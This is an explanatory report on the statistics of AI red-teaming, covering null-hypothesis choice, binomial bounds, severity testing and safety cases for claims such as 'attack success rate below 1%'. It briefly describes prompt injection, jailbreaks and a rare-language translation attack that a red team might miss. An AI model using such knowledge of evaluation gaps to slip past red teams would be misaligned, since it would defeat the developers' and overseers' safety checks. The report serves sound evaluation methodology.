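# The choice of null hypothesis in statistical bounds on AI attack success rates and residual risk

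## The claim, the test and the error rates

Before an AI system is released, developers and outside evaluators attack it and count how often the attacks succeed. They use the count to support a claim about the system, usually that the success rate for some kind of attack is below a stated threshold. The standard statistical tool for judging such a claim is the hypothesis test, in which the tester chooses a starting assumption, called the null hypothesis, and checks whether the data are strong enough to reject it. This choice determines whether the tester looks for evidence of safety, by first assuming that attacks succeed too often, or evidence of danger, by first assuming that the success rate is acceptably low.

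Developers already publish figures that could be tested this way. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes a system card (a developer's document on a model's testing) reporting that an attacker on one benchmark had a 0.2% chance of success against Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 on a single attempt, and a 2.0% chance within 15 attempts. Only the single-attempt figure would satisfy a claim of "below 1%".

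### Red teaming and the attack success rate

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before a real adversary does. *Artificial intelligence red-teaming*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". The attackers can be people or automated systems (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). They may try a jailbreak, such as talking a chatbot into helping with a crime when it should refuse, or a prompt injection, such as hiding instructions in a web page that an AI agent will read.

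In its older, qualitative use, red teaming is a search for working attacks, and one is enough to prove that a weakness exists. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a growing use of red teaming to produce numbers. In this use, an attempt is one try at a stated kind of attack, and a judge (a person, a rule or another model) decides whether it succeeded. Evaluators disagree about what should count as one attempt, which affects the figures they report.

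The attack success rate, p, is the probability that one attempt of the stated kind gets the system to produce the forbidden behaviour. A red team can't observe p directly, so it estimates p by k/n, where k is the number of successes in n attempts. The literature often calls this observed share the "attack success rate"; Chouldechova and colleagues do so, and call the unknown quantity the attack success probability. They explain the difference with an imaginary drug trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, against 40% on the old one. Those percentages describe the patients in the trial. Saying that future patients will also live longer on the new drug is an inference, and calling the drug superior is an evaluation, which also has to consider side effects and perhaps cost. Likewise, "three of 500 attempts succeeded" is a description, "p is below 1%" is an inference,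 and "the system is safe enough" is an evaluation.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that the measured value of p depends not only on the model but also on the attack method, the scoring rule, the threat model (who attacks, with what aims and means) and how attempts are sampled. A change in any of these changes the rate even if the model stays the same. Safeguards around the model matter at least as much. For a browser agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, VentureBeat reported per-attempt attack success rates of 31.5% without safeguards and 0.5% with them, citing Anthropic's system card. A claim of "below 1%" therefore has a definite meaning only for a stated system, set of attacks and criterion of success.

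### Where the claim sits in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The nuclear and aviation industries used safety cases long before AI developers took an interest in them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The objective in its sketch is that the system's probability of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths stays below one in ten million per year. A red-team result is evidence measured per attempt, so relating it to deaths per year requires a good deal of further argument.

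*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) makes the top claim that an AI assistant does not raise a certain class of risk above a threshold. One claim supporting it is that the safeguard evaluations put a conservative bound on the risk. For that to be true, the test requests must be representative of what real misusers ask for, the safeguards tested must be no stronger than those deployed, the red teamers must be more competent on average than the novices they stand in for, and the model must behave in the test as it does in use. A statement such as "attacks succeed less than 1% of the time" would belong at the same level of the argument as these assumptions, though Clymer and colleagues measure the time it takes to evade the safeguards rather than a success rate.

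Other schemes rely more on the number. *Institutional Red-Teaming* (2026), a study of the rules that govern groups of AI agents, proposes certifying a rule only if the measured rates of collapse and exploitation fall below stated budgets. But a measured rate can fall below its budget by chance even when the true rate is above it.

When a red team finds nothing, the system may be strong or the team may have been weak. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that attackers consistently extract harmful behaviour from the most advanced systems and that red teams sometimes miss vulnerabilities. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) treats a red team's failure to find anything as negative evidence, and asks for a positive argument that the team was capable and had good reason to try hard.

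Residual risk is the risk of harm that remains in deployment after safeguards and testing. NIST similarly defines it as the "portion of risk remaining after security measures have been applied". According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a risk owner in a safety-critical industry must decide whether to accept this risk or spend more on reducing it.

### Three reports and the binomial model

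Suppose a developer claims that its system's attack success rate is below 1%. The threshold, p₀, is then 1%. Three red-team reports support the claim.

| Report | Attempts (n) | Successes (k) | Observed share (k/n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 3 | 0.6% |
| B | 100 | 0 | 0% |
| C | 300 | 0 | 0% |

All three reports are invented, so the figures computed from them are not published results. Reports like these are common enough. B and C are zero-success results, meaning tests in which no attack succeeded. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives a real example, with a success rate of zero across 129 browser test scenarios.

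All three observed shares lie below 1%. To find out what they imply about p, one needs a model of how p produces counts, and the usual choice is the binomial. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the probability of exactly k successes in n attempts is

P(k successes) = C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n attempts are the successful ones. Take a system whose true rate is exactly 1%, so that the developer's claim about it is false, if only just. In 100 attempts the formula gives a 36.6% chance of no success, 37.0% of one, 18.5% of two and 7.9% of three or more. More than a third of the time, then, a red team testing this system would bring back a report identical to B.

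The formula assumes that attempts are independent, meaning that the outcome of one does not change the chances of another, and that they all share the same p. Real red teaming fits neither assumption well. An adaptive attacker learns from each failure, and in Anthropic's published tests of its browser safeguards, the attacker had 100 attempts in each environment. Kaur notes that fixed lists of prompts often come from a modest number of templates, so prompts from one template tend to succeed or fail together and the nominal n overstates how much information the test provides.

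The Opus 5 figures allow a rough check of the two assumptions together, though the calculation is not part of the published results. If every attempt had the same 0.2% chance of success and attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 15 would be 1 − 0.998¹⁵, or about 3.0%. The published figure is 2.0%. For the older Opus 4.8, the same source gives 0.5% for one attempt, which would imply 7.2% within 15, but the published figure is 5.5%. Rounding does not explain either gap, since the lowest single-attempt rates that round to these figures, 0.15% and 0.45%, would still imply 2.2% and 6.5%. The gaps would be expected if a few test scenarios were much easier to attack than the rest, because repeated attempts would then keep succeeding in the same scenarios. For reports A, B and C, it is simplest to assume for now that both assumptions hold.

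### The hypothesis test

A hypothesis test sets up two statements, exactly one of which is true. The tester assumes the null hypothesis and rejects it in favor of the alternative only if the data would be surprising were the null true. In this report, the hypotheses are about a probability. Other AI safety work uses the same terms differently. *Computational Safety for Generative AI* (2025) applies them to a single input, with "this prompt is legitimate" as the null and "this prompt is trying to get past the guardrails" as the alternative.

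The null hypothesis here is that p is at or above 1%. This is the unsafe null, and its alternative is the developer's claim that p is below 1%. The test is one-sided because only a low number of successes counts against the null. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* uses the same form for the related problem of when an evaluator who observes k successes in n independent trials may conclude that a model's true success rate at a dangerous task is below p₀.

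The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis were true, of a result at least as unfavourable to the null as the one observed. It is a different quantity from p, the attack success rate. For report B, no result could be more unfavourable to the unsafe null than zero successes, so the p-value is the chance of zero successes in 100 attempts. That chance depends on p, and the null allows any p from 1% upwards. A system with a rate of 3% would show zero successes 4.8% of the time, and a system with a rate of 1% would do so 36.6% of the time. The tester has to use the rate that is hardest to rule out, which is always the threshold, so B's p-value is 0.366.

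The 36.6% figure is the probability of getting results this good, assuming the system is over the threshold. It is not the probability that the system is over the threshold.

By convention, testers reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is 0.05 or less. B's p-value is well above that, so they cannot reject the null hypothesis that the system is unsafe. This does not show that the system is unsafe, because testing a system that no attack could break would have produced the same report.

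A Type I error is rejecting a true null hypothesis, and a Type II error is failing to reject a false one. Under the unsafe null, a Type I error is a false certification, in which the tester declares the rate below the threshold when it is not. Suppose the developer ignores the convention and declares the rate below 1% whenever 100 attempts produce no success. A system at exactly 1% passes 36.6% of the time, which is the rule's Type I error rate. A system with a true rate of 0.2% should pass, but the rule's Type II error rate for that system is 18.1%, the chance that at least one of the 100 attempts succeeds.

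Power is the probability that a test rejects a false null hypothesis, or one minus the Type II error rate. The developer's rule has a power of 81.9% at a true rate of 0.2%, but only 60.6% at 0.5%, which is still within the claim. A power figure therefore means little without the true rate it assumes. The high power at 0.2% is also not much of a reason to favor the rule, because the rule passes more than a third of systems at the threshold. The rule already requires zero successes in 100 attempts, so the only way to lower the Type I error rate is to make more attempts.

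Published power figures for AI evaluations often apply to comparisons of two models, which Kaur distinguishes from certification, where the aim is to bound one model's rate. Kaur calculates that AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful prompts, has only a 22.6% chance of detecting a difference between two models with attack success rates of 1% and 0.5%, and that 80% power would take about 3,679 prompts per model. Certification is easier, so a benchmark too small to rank two models may still be large enough to support a claim that either one's rate is below a threshold. However, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi find several widely cited evaluations underpowered at the thresholds that the accompanying policy claims imply.

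The mathematics doesn't require a tester to start from the unsafe null. A tester could instead start from the safe null, that p is at or below 1%, and look for evidence that p is higher. The claims that reports A, B and C can make about their system therefore depend on which null hypothesis their test started from. They also depend on how likely a system over the threshold would have been to produce a worse result than the one observed. If one of the reports establishes that p is below 1%, the developer still has to work out what that bound implies for deployment, where attackers choose their own methods and can try as often as they like.

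## Two ways to set the null hypothesis

A tester can compare an attack success rate p with a threshold p₀ by starting from either side of the threshold. With H₀ standing for the null hypothesis and H₁ for its alternative, the two tests are:

- Unsafe null: H₀ is p ≥ p₀, and H₁ is p < p₀.
- Safe null: H₀ is p ≤ p₀, and H₁ is p > p₀.

With a threshold of 1%, they differ as follows.

| | Unsafe null | Safe null |
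|---|---|---|
| Starting assumption | The rate is 1% or higher | The rate is 1% or lower |
| Evidence against it | Few successes | Many successes |
| Meaning of rejection | The rate is below 1% | The rate is above 1% |
| Meaning of non-rejection | The tester has not established the safety claim | The tester has not established a breach |
| Mistake that the 5% level limits | False certification | False alarm, declaring a breach where there is none |
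| Mistake that it does not limit | Failing a system that is below 1% | Missing a system that is above 1% |

The 5% level limits only Type I errors. Type II errors can be far more common, depending on the true attack success rate and the number of attempts. Under the unsafe null, the 5% level therefore limits the risk of approving a system that could harm people, while under the safe null it limits the developer's risk of having a safe system judged unsafe. Quality inspectors call these the consumer's risk and the producer's risk.

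The hypothesis labeled H₀ does not always match the null used in the calculation. Kaur labels acceptable risk H₀ and elevated risk H₁, which looks like the safe null. But Kaur also calculates that requiring 299 prompts without a harmful response keeps the probability of false certification below 5% when the true rate of harmful responses is 1%. This calculation uses the unsafe null, because it assumes a system with a 1% rate and works out how often that system would produce no harmful responses.

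Safety-case wording can be just as ambiguous. The template in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes an evaluation showing "risk rate r ≤ threshold t within statistical confidence interval". A confidence interval is a range of rates consistent with the data. The phrase could mean that the whole interval must lie below t, in which case the developer must reject the unsafe null. It could also mean that only part of the interval must lie below t, which is much easier because the developer only has to avoid rejecting the safe null.

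In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) describes AI alignment as a problem of finding evidence of absence and argues that researchers should scrutinise every safety claim "as though it were false". The unsafe null is a statistical version of that principle.

### The three reports under the unsafe null

Under the unsafe null, the p-value is the probability of k successes or fewer at a rate of 1%, which is P(0) + P(1) + … + P(k). For the three reports, the sums are:

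- Report A (3 in 500): 0.0066 + 0.0332 + 0.0836 + 0.1402 = 0.264
- Report B (0 in 100): 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.366
- Report C (0 in 300): 0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049

Only C's p-value is 0.05 or less, so only C supports the claim that p is below 1%.

Report A's three successes in 500 attempts are too many to reject the unsafe null, even though it has the most attempts of the three reports and its observed share of 0.6% is well under the 1% threshold. A system at exactly 1% averages five successes in 500 attempts and will often give three or fewer by luck. With 500 attempts, the test rejects the unsafe null only if there is at most one success.

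Report C only just qualifies, because with 298 attempts instead of 300, its p-value would have been slightly above 0.05. One success in the 300 attempts would have raised the p-value to 0.198, so the verdict would change if the judge had missed one successful attack.

### The same reports under the safe null

Under the safe null, the tester looks for too many successes to attribute to chance. The p-value is now the probability of k or more successes. The tester again calculates it at a success rate of 1%, because that is the rate allowed by the safe null that makes a high count most likely.

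For report A, the quickest way is to subtract the probability of zero, one or two successes from 1:

1 − (0.0066 + 0.0332 + 0.0836) = 0.877

For reports B and C, every possible result has zero or more successes, so the p-value is 1. None of the three reports comes close to rejecting the safe null.

| Report | Result | p-value, unsafe null | p-value, safe null |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 in 500 | 0.264 | 0.877 |
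| B | 0 in 100 | 0.366 | 1 |
| C | 0 in 300 | 0.049 | 1 |

The high values in the last column mean only that a system at the threshold would often, or always, give at least this many successes. They are not probabilities that the system is safe.

Rejecting the safe null would show that attacks succeed more than 1% of the time, but not that the successful attacks do any damage. *A statistical assessment of differences and equivalences*, on field trials of genetically modified crops, makes a similar objection to calling proof of a difference "proof of hazard", because many differences between modified and ordinary plants pose no hazard to human health.

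### Three verdicts

A tester who runs both tests can reach one of three verdicts. At the 5% level, rejecting the unsafe null shows that the rate is below the threshold, and rejecting the safe null shows that it is above. If the tester rejects neither, the result is undecided. The tester can never reject both, because both p-values include the probability of exactly k successes. They therefore add up to more than 1, so at least one must be above 0.05.

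The number of attempts determines which results lead to which verdict. The binomial formula gives these ranges for a threshold of 1%:

| Attempts | Successes that show a rate below 1% | Successes that leave it undecided | Successes that show a rate above 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | None possible | 0 or 1 | 2 or more |
| 100 | None possible | 0 to 3 | 4 or more |
| 300 | 0 | 1 to 6 | 7 or more |
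| 500 | 0 or 1 | 2 to 9 | 10 or more |

Reports A and B are both inconclusive, but a developer could present either as a pass without writing anything false. For Report A, the developer could cite the observed rate of 0.6%, which is below the 1% threshold, or say that there was no statistically significant evidence of a rate above 1%. For Report B, the developer could say that no attack succeeded.

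An undecided result does not mean that the true rate is close to the threshold. An unbreakable system would produce report B every time, but a system with a 2% attack success rate would also produce it 13% of the time.

### The fallacy of non-rejection

Failing to reject a null hypothesis does not confirm it. Under the safe null, tests with no successes in 10 attempts and in 10,000 attempts both have a p-value of 1, even though the larger test gives overwhelming evidence that the rate is below 1% and the smaller one gives hardly any. Under the unsafe null, the p-value is 0.904 for the smaller test and practically zero for the larger one.

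*Addressing common inferential mistakes when failing to reject the null-hypothesis* (Schmidt, Heimel and Cui, 2025) gives an example from a trial of rivaroxaban, a drug that prevents blood clots and can cause bleeding. In one group of patients, the estimated hazard ratio for the most serious kinds of bleeding was 0.86. A hazard ratio compares how quickly events occur with and without treatment, so a value below 1 favours the drug. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.40 to 1.87, and the p-value for the null hypothesis of no difference was 0.71. The trial's published conclusion was that there was "no increase in intracranial or fatal bleeding", although the data were compatible with an 87% increase in the hazard.

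As a remedy, Schmidt and colleagues propose deciding how large an increase would be tolerable and making "the increase is at least this large" the null hypothesis. With an illustrative hazard ratio of 1.25 as the null, the p-value is 0.17, so the trial did not rule out an intolerable increase. They contrast this with a hypothetical estimate of 1.15 and an interval from 1.06 to 1.24. In that case the drug raises the risk of bleeding, but the whole interval is below 1.25, so the result supports calling the drug relatively safe.

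The same can happen with attack success rates. One success in 500 attempts shows that the attack can work, but it also gives a p-value of 0.040 under the unsafe null, which supports the claim that the success rate is below 1%. One success does not refute this claim, because the claim is about how often attacks succeed.

Schmidt and colleagues also compare two hazard ratios that each have a p-value of 0.71 against "no difference". One is 0.86, with an interval from 0.39 to 1.91, and the other is 1.00, with an interval from 0.99 to 1.01. The first interval includes both a large benefit and a large harm, while the second excludes any difference that would matter to a patient. A tester who reported both results only as "not significant" would hide this contrast.

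Regulators in other fields have faced this problem. According to *Revised guidance on the risk assessment of plant protection products on bees*, from the European Food Safety Authority, studies of pesticides usually start from the hypothesis of no effect, and people often interpret a failure to disprove it as a complete lack of effects. For field studies, the guidance starts instead from the assumption that the product causes adverse effects. Mayo (1985) lists the meaning of "no proof of unsafety" among the controversial questions that came out of a US drug safety review in the 1960s. A developer who relies on the safe null may have little evidence of safety beyond the lack of proof that the system is unsafe.

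### The incentive to run a small test

If failing to reject the safe null counts as a pass, a developer benefits from testing less. Zero successes in 10 attempts passes. One success in 10 also passes, even though the observed rate is ten times the 1% threshold, because a system with a true success rate of exactly 1% would give at least one success in 10 attempts 9.6% of the time.

The table compares a poor system, which has a true rate of 5%, with a good one, which has a true rate of 0.1%. The poor system's developer passes it unless the test rejects the safe null, while the good system's developer passes it only if the test rejects the unsafe null.

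| Attempts | Chance that the poor system passes (safe null) | Chance that the good system passes (unsafe null) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91% | 0% |
| 100 | 26% | 0% |
| 300 | 0.7% | 74% |
| 500 | 0.02% | 91% |

Under the safe null, the developer of the poor system has the best chance of passing by stopping at 10 attempts, and any large increase in testing makes failure more likely. Under the unsafe null, the developer of the good system can't pass with 100 attempts, and so has a reason to run more. The poor system would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing under the unsafe null, even with 300 attempts.

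*The use of statistical tools in field testing of putative effects* (Semenov, Elsas and colleagues, 2013) discusses the same incentive in trials of genetically modified crops. If safety must be shown by rejecting the null hypothesis, those who claim it have a reason to run trials with enough replication and power. Replication is expensive. One power analysis the paper cites used 20 fields a year for three years to detect a 1.5-fold difference with more than 80% power. An applicant who runs a much smaller trial under a null of "no difference" saves money and is less likely to find a difference.

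The unsafe null has its own weakness, because the test counts attempts regardless of their quality. A developer could reach 300 attempts by repeating a few weak attacks with small changes in wording. Semenov and colleagues describe the equivalent mistake in field trials, pseudoreplication, in which researchers treat repeated measurements of one plot as measurements of separate plots. This makes confidence intervals too narrow and raises the rate of Type I errors. Under the unsafe null, a Type I error is a false certification, so padding the test this way removes the protection that the 5% level should provide.

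Navaie treats a small sample more carefully. In a pilot study of ten papers on AI alignment, Navaie found none that cited independent verification of its central claim, and gave a 95% interval reaching 27.8% rather than concluding that the true share was zero. A red team that reported 0 successes in 10 attempts with the same interval could hardly present it as support for an attack success rate below 1%.

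### When the claim is that an attack works

The unsafe null is the right starting point for a developer's safety claim because it assumes the opposite of what the developer wants to show. For the same reason, someone who wants to show that an attack works has to reject the hypothesis that it does not work well enough. *Bayes factors for superiority, non-inferiority, and equivalence designs* explains that clinical researchers also choose the null according to the aim of the trial. A trial meant to show that one drug is better than another therefore has a different null from one meant to show that it is no worse.

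*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, uses an explicit test of this kind to compare how well the safeguards of several leading models withstand attack. It counts an attack as working against a model in a given area of risk only if the attack succeeds on at least 75% (54) of the 72 requests for that area.

In an appendix on the cost of finding such an attack, Timm and colleagues frame the decision as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the attack's success rate is 75%, and the alternative is that it is at least 85%. They want a false-acceptance rate of no more than 5% and a power of at least 80%, which by their formula requires 103 attempts. False acceptance here means confirming an attack that does not meet the standard, so the 5% limit guards against overstating how weak a model is.

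However, the pass mark in the appendix, 78 successes in 103 attempts (75%, rounded up), does not fit those error rates. By the binomial formula, an attack with a true rate of exactly 75% would pass about 48% of the time. Timm and colleagues discount an attack's measured rate before calculating its chance of passing, but this only lowers the chance to about 37% for a measured rate of 75%. Limiting false acceptance to 5% would require a pass mark of 85, and an attack with a true rate of 85% would then pass about 80% of the time, as the sample-size formula intends. These calculations do not appear in the appendix. The lower pass mark makes attacks seem easier to confirm, and therefore cheaper to find, but it probably has little effect on the comparison between models, since their order stayed the same when Timm and colleagues varied the 75% threshold between 60% and 90%.

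This test can't also support a developer's claim that attacks rarely succeed. An attack that succeeds on 53 of the 72 requests falls short of the standard, though it works almost three-quarters of the time. If a developer cited the absence of any confirmed attack as evidence for "below 1%", it would commit the fallacy of non-rejection with a threshold 75 times too high. Timm and colleagues found no working attack against two of the newest models, but they avoid this mistake by stating that the result does not guarantee the models' security.

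### Rates at the threshold and choices made after the test

A system with a rate of exactly 1% satisfies both null hypotheses, since each includes the threshold. The developer's claim of "below 1%" and the claim that the system breaches the threshold are therefore both false. If a tester makes 500 attempts and runs both tests, the verdict will be "below" 4.0% of the time, "above" 3.1% of the time and "undecided" 92.9% of the time. The first two figures are under 5% because successes come in whole numbers, so no cutoff gives exactly 5%. For instance, rejecting the unsafe null with up to two successes instead of one would raise the false certification rate from 4.0% to 12.3%.

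"Undecided" is also the best verdict available for a system exactly at the threshold. Schmidt and colleagues point out that data can never establish that a quantity equals one exact value, because that would take an estimate with no bias and infinite precision, so no test can show that a rate is exactly 1% or exactly zero. A system slightly below the threshold is in much the same position. The claim is true of a system with a rate of 0.9%, but that system would pass a test of 300 attempts only 6.6% of the time, compared with 4.9% for a system at 1%.

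These error rates hold only if the tester chooses the null hypothesis before seeing the result. Suppose a developer first tries to reject the unsafe null and, if that fails, switches to the safe null and reports no significant evidence of a breach. With 500 attempts, anything up to nine successes then counts as a pass. A system at exactly 1% would pass 96.9% of the time instead of 4.0%, even though each test is valid on its own.

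Changing the threshold after seeing the result causes a different problem. If the developer with report A restated the claim as "below 2%", the p-value under the unsafe null would fall from 0.264 to 0.0098. The new claim is a fair description of what the data support, and an upper bound is a systematic way to find the lowest threshold that a result can support. But if the safety case requires a rate below 1%, the new claim doesn't meet that requirement. The threshold should depend on how much risk the deployment can tolerate, which the test result doesn't change. Kaur recommends working out, before running an evaluation, which claims it could support. Doing this would have shown report B's developer that 100 attempts could never establish "below 1%".

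A developer can also choose the claim after the test, by trying many kinds of attack and reporting only those with good results. Suppose a red team tests 20 kinds of attack independently, with 300 attempts each, and every kind has a true success rate of exactly 1%. There is a 63% chance that at least one kind has no successes, which would seem to support the claim that its rate is below 1%. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi provide corrections for evaluations that test several capabilities at once. One of them, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% level by the number of tests. With 20 tests, each p-value would have to be 0.0025 or less, so a result like report C's would no longer be enough. The developer does not need the correction if it claims that all 20 rates are below 1% and requires every test to reject its unsafe null. If that claim is false, at least one kind of attack has a rate of 1%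 or more, and that kind has at most a 5% chance of passing its test.

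## How severely a result tests the claim

Two results can both be "undecided" but differ in how severely they test the claim. Neither zero successes in 10 attempts nor zero in 100 establishes that the attack success rate is below 1%, but the longer test gave an unsafe system ten times as many chances to fail. Severity is the probability that the test would have given a result less favourable to the claim if the claim were false, and it is higher for the longer test.

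### Popper and Mayo

The idea comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, who thought it was a mistake to ask how probable a theory is and wanted to know instead which tests it had withstood. In his view, an observation supports a theory only if it comes from a serious attempt to refute it. In *Critical Rationalism and Its Failure to Withstand Critical Scrutiny* (2006), the philosopher Deborah Mayo quotes his advice to look for faults "where these might be expected in the light of all our knowledge".

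Popper did not explain how to measure the severity of a statistical test. According to *Severe Testing as a Basic Concept in a Neyman–Pearson Philosophy of Induction* (Mayo and Spanos, 2006), he also held that passing severe tests gives no warrant for relying on a theory in future. That would be little help to a developer, who has to rely on test results when deciding whether to release a system.

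Mayo's account uses the error probabilities of ordinary statistical tests. *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity in Popper's philosophy* (2024) explains that severity in her sense, unlike Popper's, refers to how often a test procedure would go wrong over a hypothetical series of repetitions. Mayo and Spanos define it with two conditions. A hypothesis H passes a severe test with a result x₀ if:

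- (S-1) x₀ agrees with H, and
- (S-2) if H were false, the test would very probably have given a result that agrees with H less well than x₀ does.

Mayo and Spanos give the example of a student who gets a very high score on a difficult exam. If a student who had not mastered most of the material would almost never score so high, the score is good evidence that this student has mastered it. They think it is beside the point that people who always draw this inference are rarely wrong, because the question is what the score indicates about one student. A developer similarly wants to know what a test result indicates about one system.

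Severity depends on the test, the result and the claim together, so the same red-team report can test one claim severely and another hardly at all.

### The severity of "below 1%"

Suppose that k of n attempts succeed, and the claim is that p is below some threshold p₁. Fewer successes fit this claim better, so a less favourable result is one with more than k successes. The severity is therefore

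severity of "p < p₁" = P(more than k successes, if p = p₁) = 1 − [P(0) + P(1) + … + P(k)]

where the binomial formula gives each term. For a zero-success result, this simplifies to 1 − (1 − p₁)ⁿ.

As with the p-value, the tester calculates severity at the threshold, because that is the unsafe rate hardest to rule out. Ruling out only a higher rate would leave open the unsafe rates closer to the threshold. Mayo (2025) illustrates this point with swans in *Severe Testing*. One white swan refutes the hypothesis that all swans are black, but it is a poor test of the claim that 90% of swans are white, because it leaves so many other percentages open.

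The formula gives these severities for the three reports and for a very small test:

| Result | "Below 0.5%" | "Below 1%" | "Below 2%" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 in 10 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Report B (0 in 100) | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| Report A (3 in 500) | 0.24 | 0.74 | 0.99 |
| Report C (0 in 300) | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.998 |

No AI safety paper appears to apply Mayo's severity by name, so these figures and the other severity calculations for attack tests below have no published source. Some AI researchers have made related arguments. Navaie wants safety results to remain provisional until they have survived hostile scrutiny. Mossel (2026) applies Popper's principle that scientific claims must be refutable to reports that language models can derive new science, and criticises those reports partly for leaving out failed attempts. *Form, Not Content?* (2026) lists two of Mayo's works on severity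 in its references, but it evaluates how small code models repair their own errors rather than safety.

Report A tests "below 1%" more severely than report B does. A's red team broke the system three times and B's never did, but A's 400 extra attempts matter more than those three successes. Report B tests "below 0.5%" more severely, because A's observed share of 0.6% is above that threshold. A's result therefore fails condition S-1, which requires the result to agree with the claim.

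Report C tests the claim "below 1%" with a severity of 0.95, but the stronger claim "below 0.5%" with a severity of only 0.78. Mayo and Spanos recommend calculating severity at several thresholds and stating which claims the data do not warrant, since that shows where more testing would help.

Low severity for a claim is not evidence against it. Zero successes in 10 attempts is poor evidence either that the attack success rate is below 1% or that it is above 1%. The result gives the first claim a severity of 0.10 and the second a severity of zero, because no test can have fewer than zero successes.

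### What each null hypothesis guarantees

The sum in square brackets in the severity formula is the p-value under the unsafe null. The severity of the claim "below 1%" is therefore one minus that p-value, which for report A is 1 − 0.264 = 0.736. Severity doesn't depend on which hypothesis the tester called the null. Two testers who each saw three successes in 500 attempts would both get 0.736, even if one started from the safe null and the other from the unsafe null.

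Mayo and Spanos use severity in this way to check conclusions from tests that other people designed. In their example, the null hypothesis is that a mean, such as the concentration of lead in blood, is at most 12. A sample of 100 has a mean of 12.3, just short of the 12.4 needed to reject the null. An optimist, Ms Rosy, concludes that the true mean is no higher than 12.1. Her conclusion has a severity of only 0.16, because a true mean of 12.1 would produce a sample mean of 12.3 or less 84% of the time. With the same data, the conclusion that the true mean is no higher than 13 has a severity of 0.9997. Like the safe null, the null in this test assumes the desirable state of affairs, and severity shows how much Ms Rosy can conclude when the test fails to reject it.

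Before the data come in, the choice of null determines the lowest severity that a pass can have. With 500 attempts and a threshold of 1%, the possible passes are:

| Rule for a pass | Successes that pass | Severity of "below 1%" |
|---|---|---|
| Reject the unsafe null | 0 or 1 | 0.96 to 0.99 |
| Fail to reject the safe null | 0 to 9 | 0.03 to 0.99 |

Rejecting the unsafe null at the 5% level requires a p-value of at most 0.05, so every pass has a severity of at least 0.95. *Confirming the Null* (2024) uses similar reasoning for equivalence tests, which are used to show that a quantity lies within a stated margin. If the margin is strict enough, a theory whose prediction error passes such a test has passed a severe test in Mayo's sense. A stricter significance level makes the test more severe.

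Failing to reject the safe null does not guarantee that the safety claim was severely tested. The worst result that still passes is one success short of rejection. Its severity is the probability that the test would have rejected the null if the attack success rate were exactly 1%, which is at most 0.05 for a test at the 5% level. With 10 attempts, a result with one success still passes, and its severity is 0.004. Mayo's *Severe Testing* (2019) holds that a claim has not passed a severe test if little or nothing was done that would have refuted it, and such a pass does not meet this minimal requirement.

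Jerzy Neyman suggested a partial remedy in the 1950s. He argued that failing to reject a null hypothesis supports it only if the test had high power, such as 0.95, to detect an error large enough to matter. In the 500-attempt example, the safe-null test has a power of 0.96 against a true rate of 3.2%. A pass therefore guarantees a severity of at least 0.96 for the claim "below 3.2%", but almost no severity for "below 1%".

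However, power does not depend on the actual result. In the example with a null of 12, the test has a power of only 0.169 against a true mean of 12.2. If the sample mean were 11.8, well below the cutoff, the claim "no higher than 12.2" would have a severity of 0.977. The two measures are easy to confuse, and in The Bactra Review, a reviewer of Mayo's 1996 book *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge* admits to having confused them.

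### When the red team could not have found the fault

The severity formula assumes that the red team's attempts resemble the attempts the claim covers. If they don't, the formula can assign high severity to a test that had no chance of finding the fault.

Suppose that real attackers translate their request into a rarely spoken language in one attempt out of 20. Translated requests succeed 40% of the time, and all other attempts fail. The attack success rate is 0.05 × 0.40 = 2%, so the claim of "below 1%" is false. A red team makes 300 attempts without a success and submits report C. The formula gives a severity of 0.95, but the chance that the red team would have found the fault depends on how many requests it translated:

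| Translated requests among the 300 attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 15, as among real attackers | 99.95% |
| 3 | 78% |
| 1 | 40% |
| 0 | 0% |

If a red team never thinks of translation, its chance of finding the fault is zero however many attempts it makes. With 3,000 untranslated attempts, the severity from the formula differs from 1 by less than one part in a trillion, but that severity applies only to the claim that untranslated attacks succeed less than 1% of the time. The attempts do not test the developer's claim about real attackers.

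Mayo's severity requirement applies to the whole method, including the design of the experiment. Mayo considers good error rates necessary for severity but not sufficient, and doesn't think a sincere effort to find flaws is enough either. The red team in the example could have worked honestly for months without testing the claim severely. Popper asks for more than sincere effort. He advises testers to look for faults where current knowledge suggests they might be, so the red team would have to try attacks that have worked on similar systems.

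A red team can provide some evidence of its ability by attacking a system with a known weakness. Kaur calls for such a positive control, a reference model known to have the dangerous capability, and notes that laboratories routinely build these models but almost never report how often their procedures succeed against them. Suppose the red team makes 300 attempts against a control system that has the translation flaw and a known attack success rate of 2%. If its attempts resembled those of real attackers, it would almost certainly succeed at least once, so zero successes would reveal the gap in its methods.

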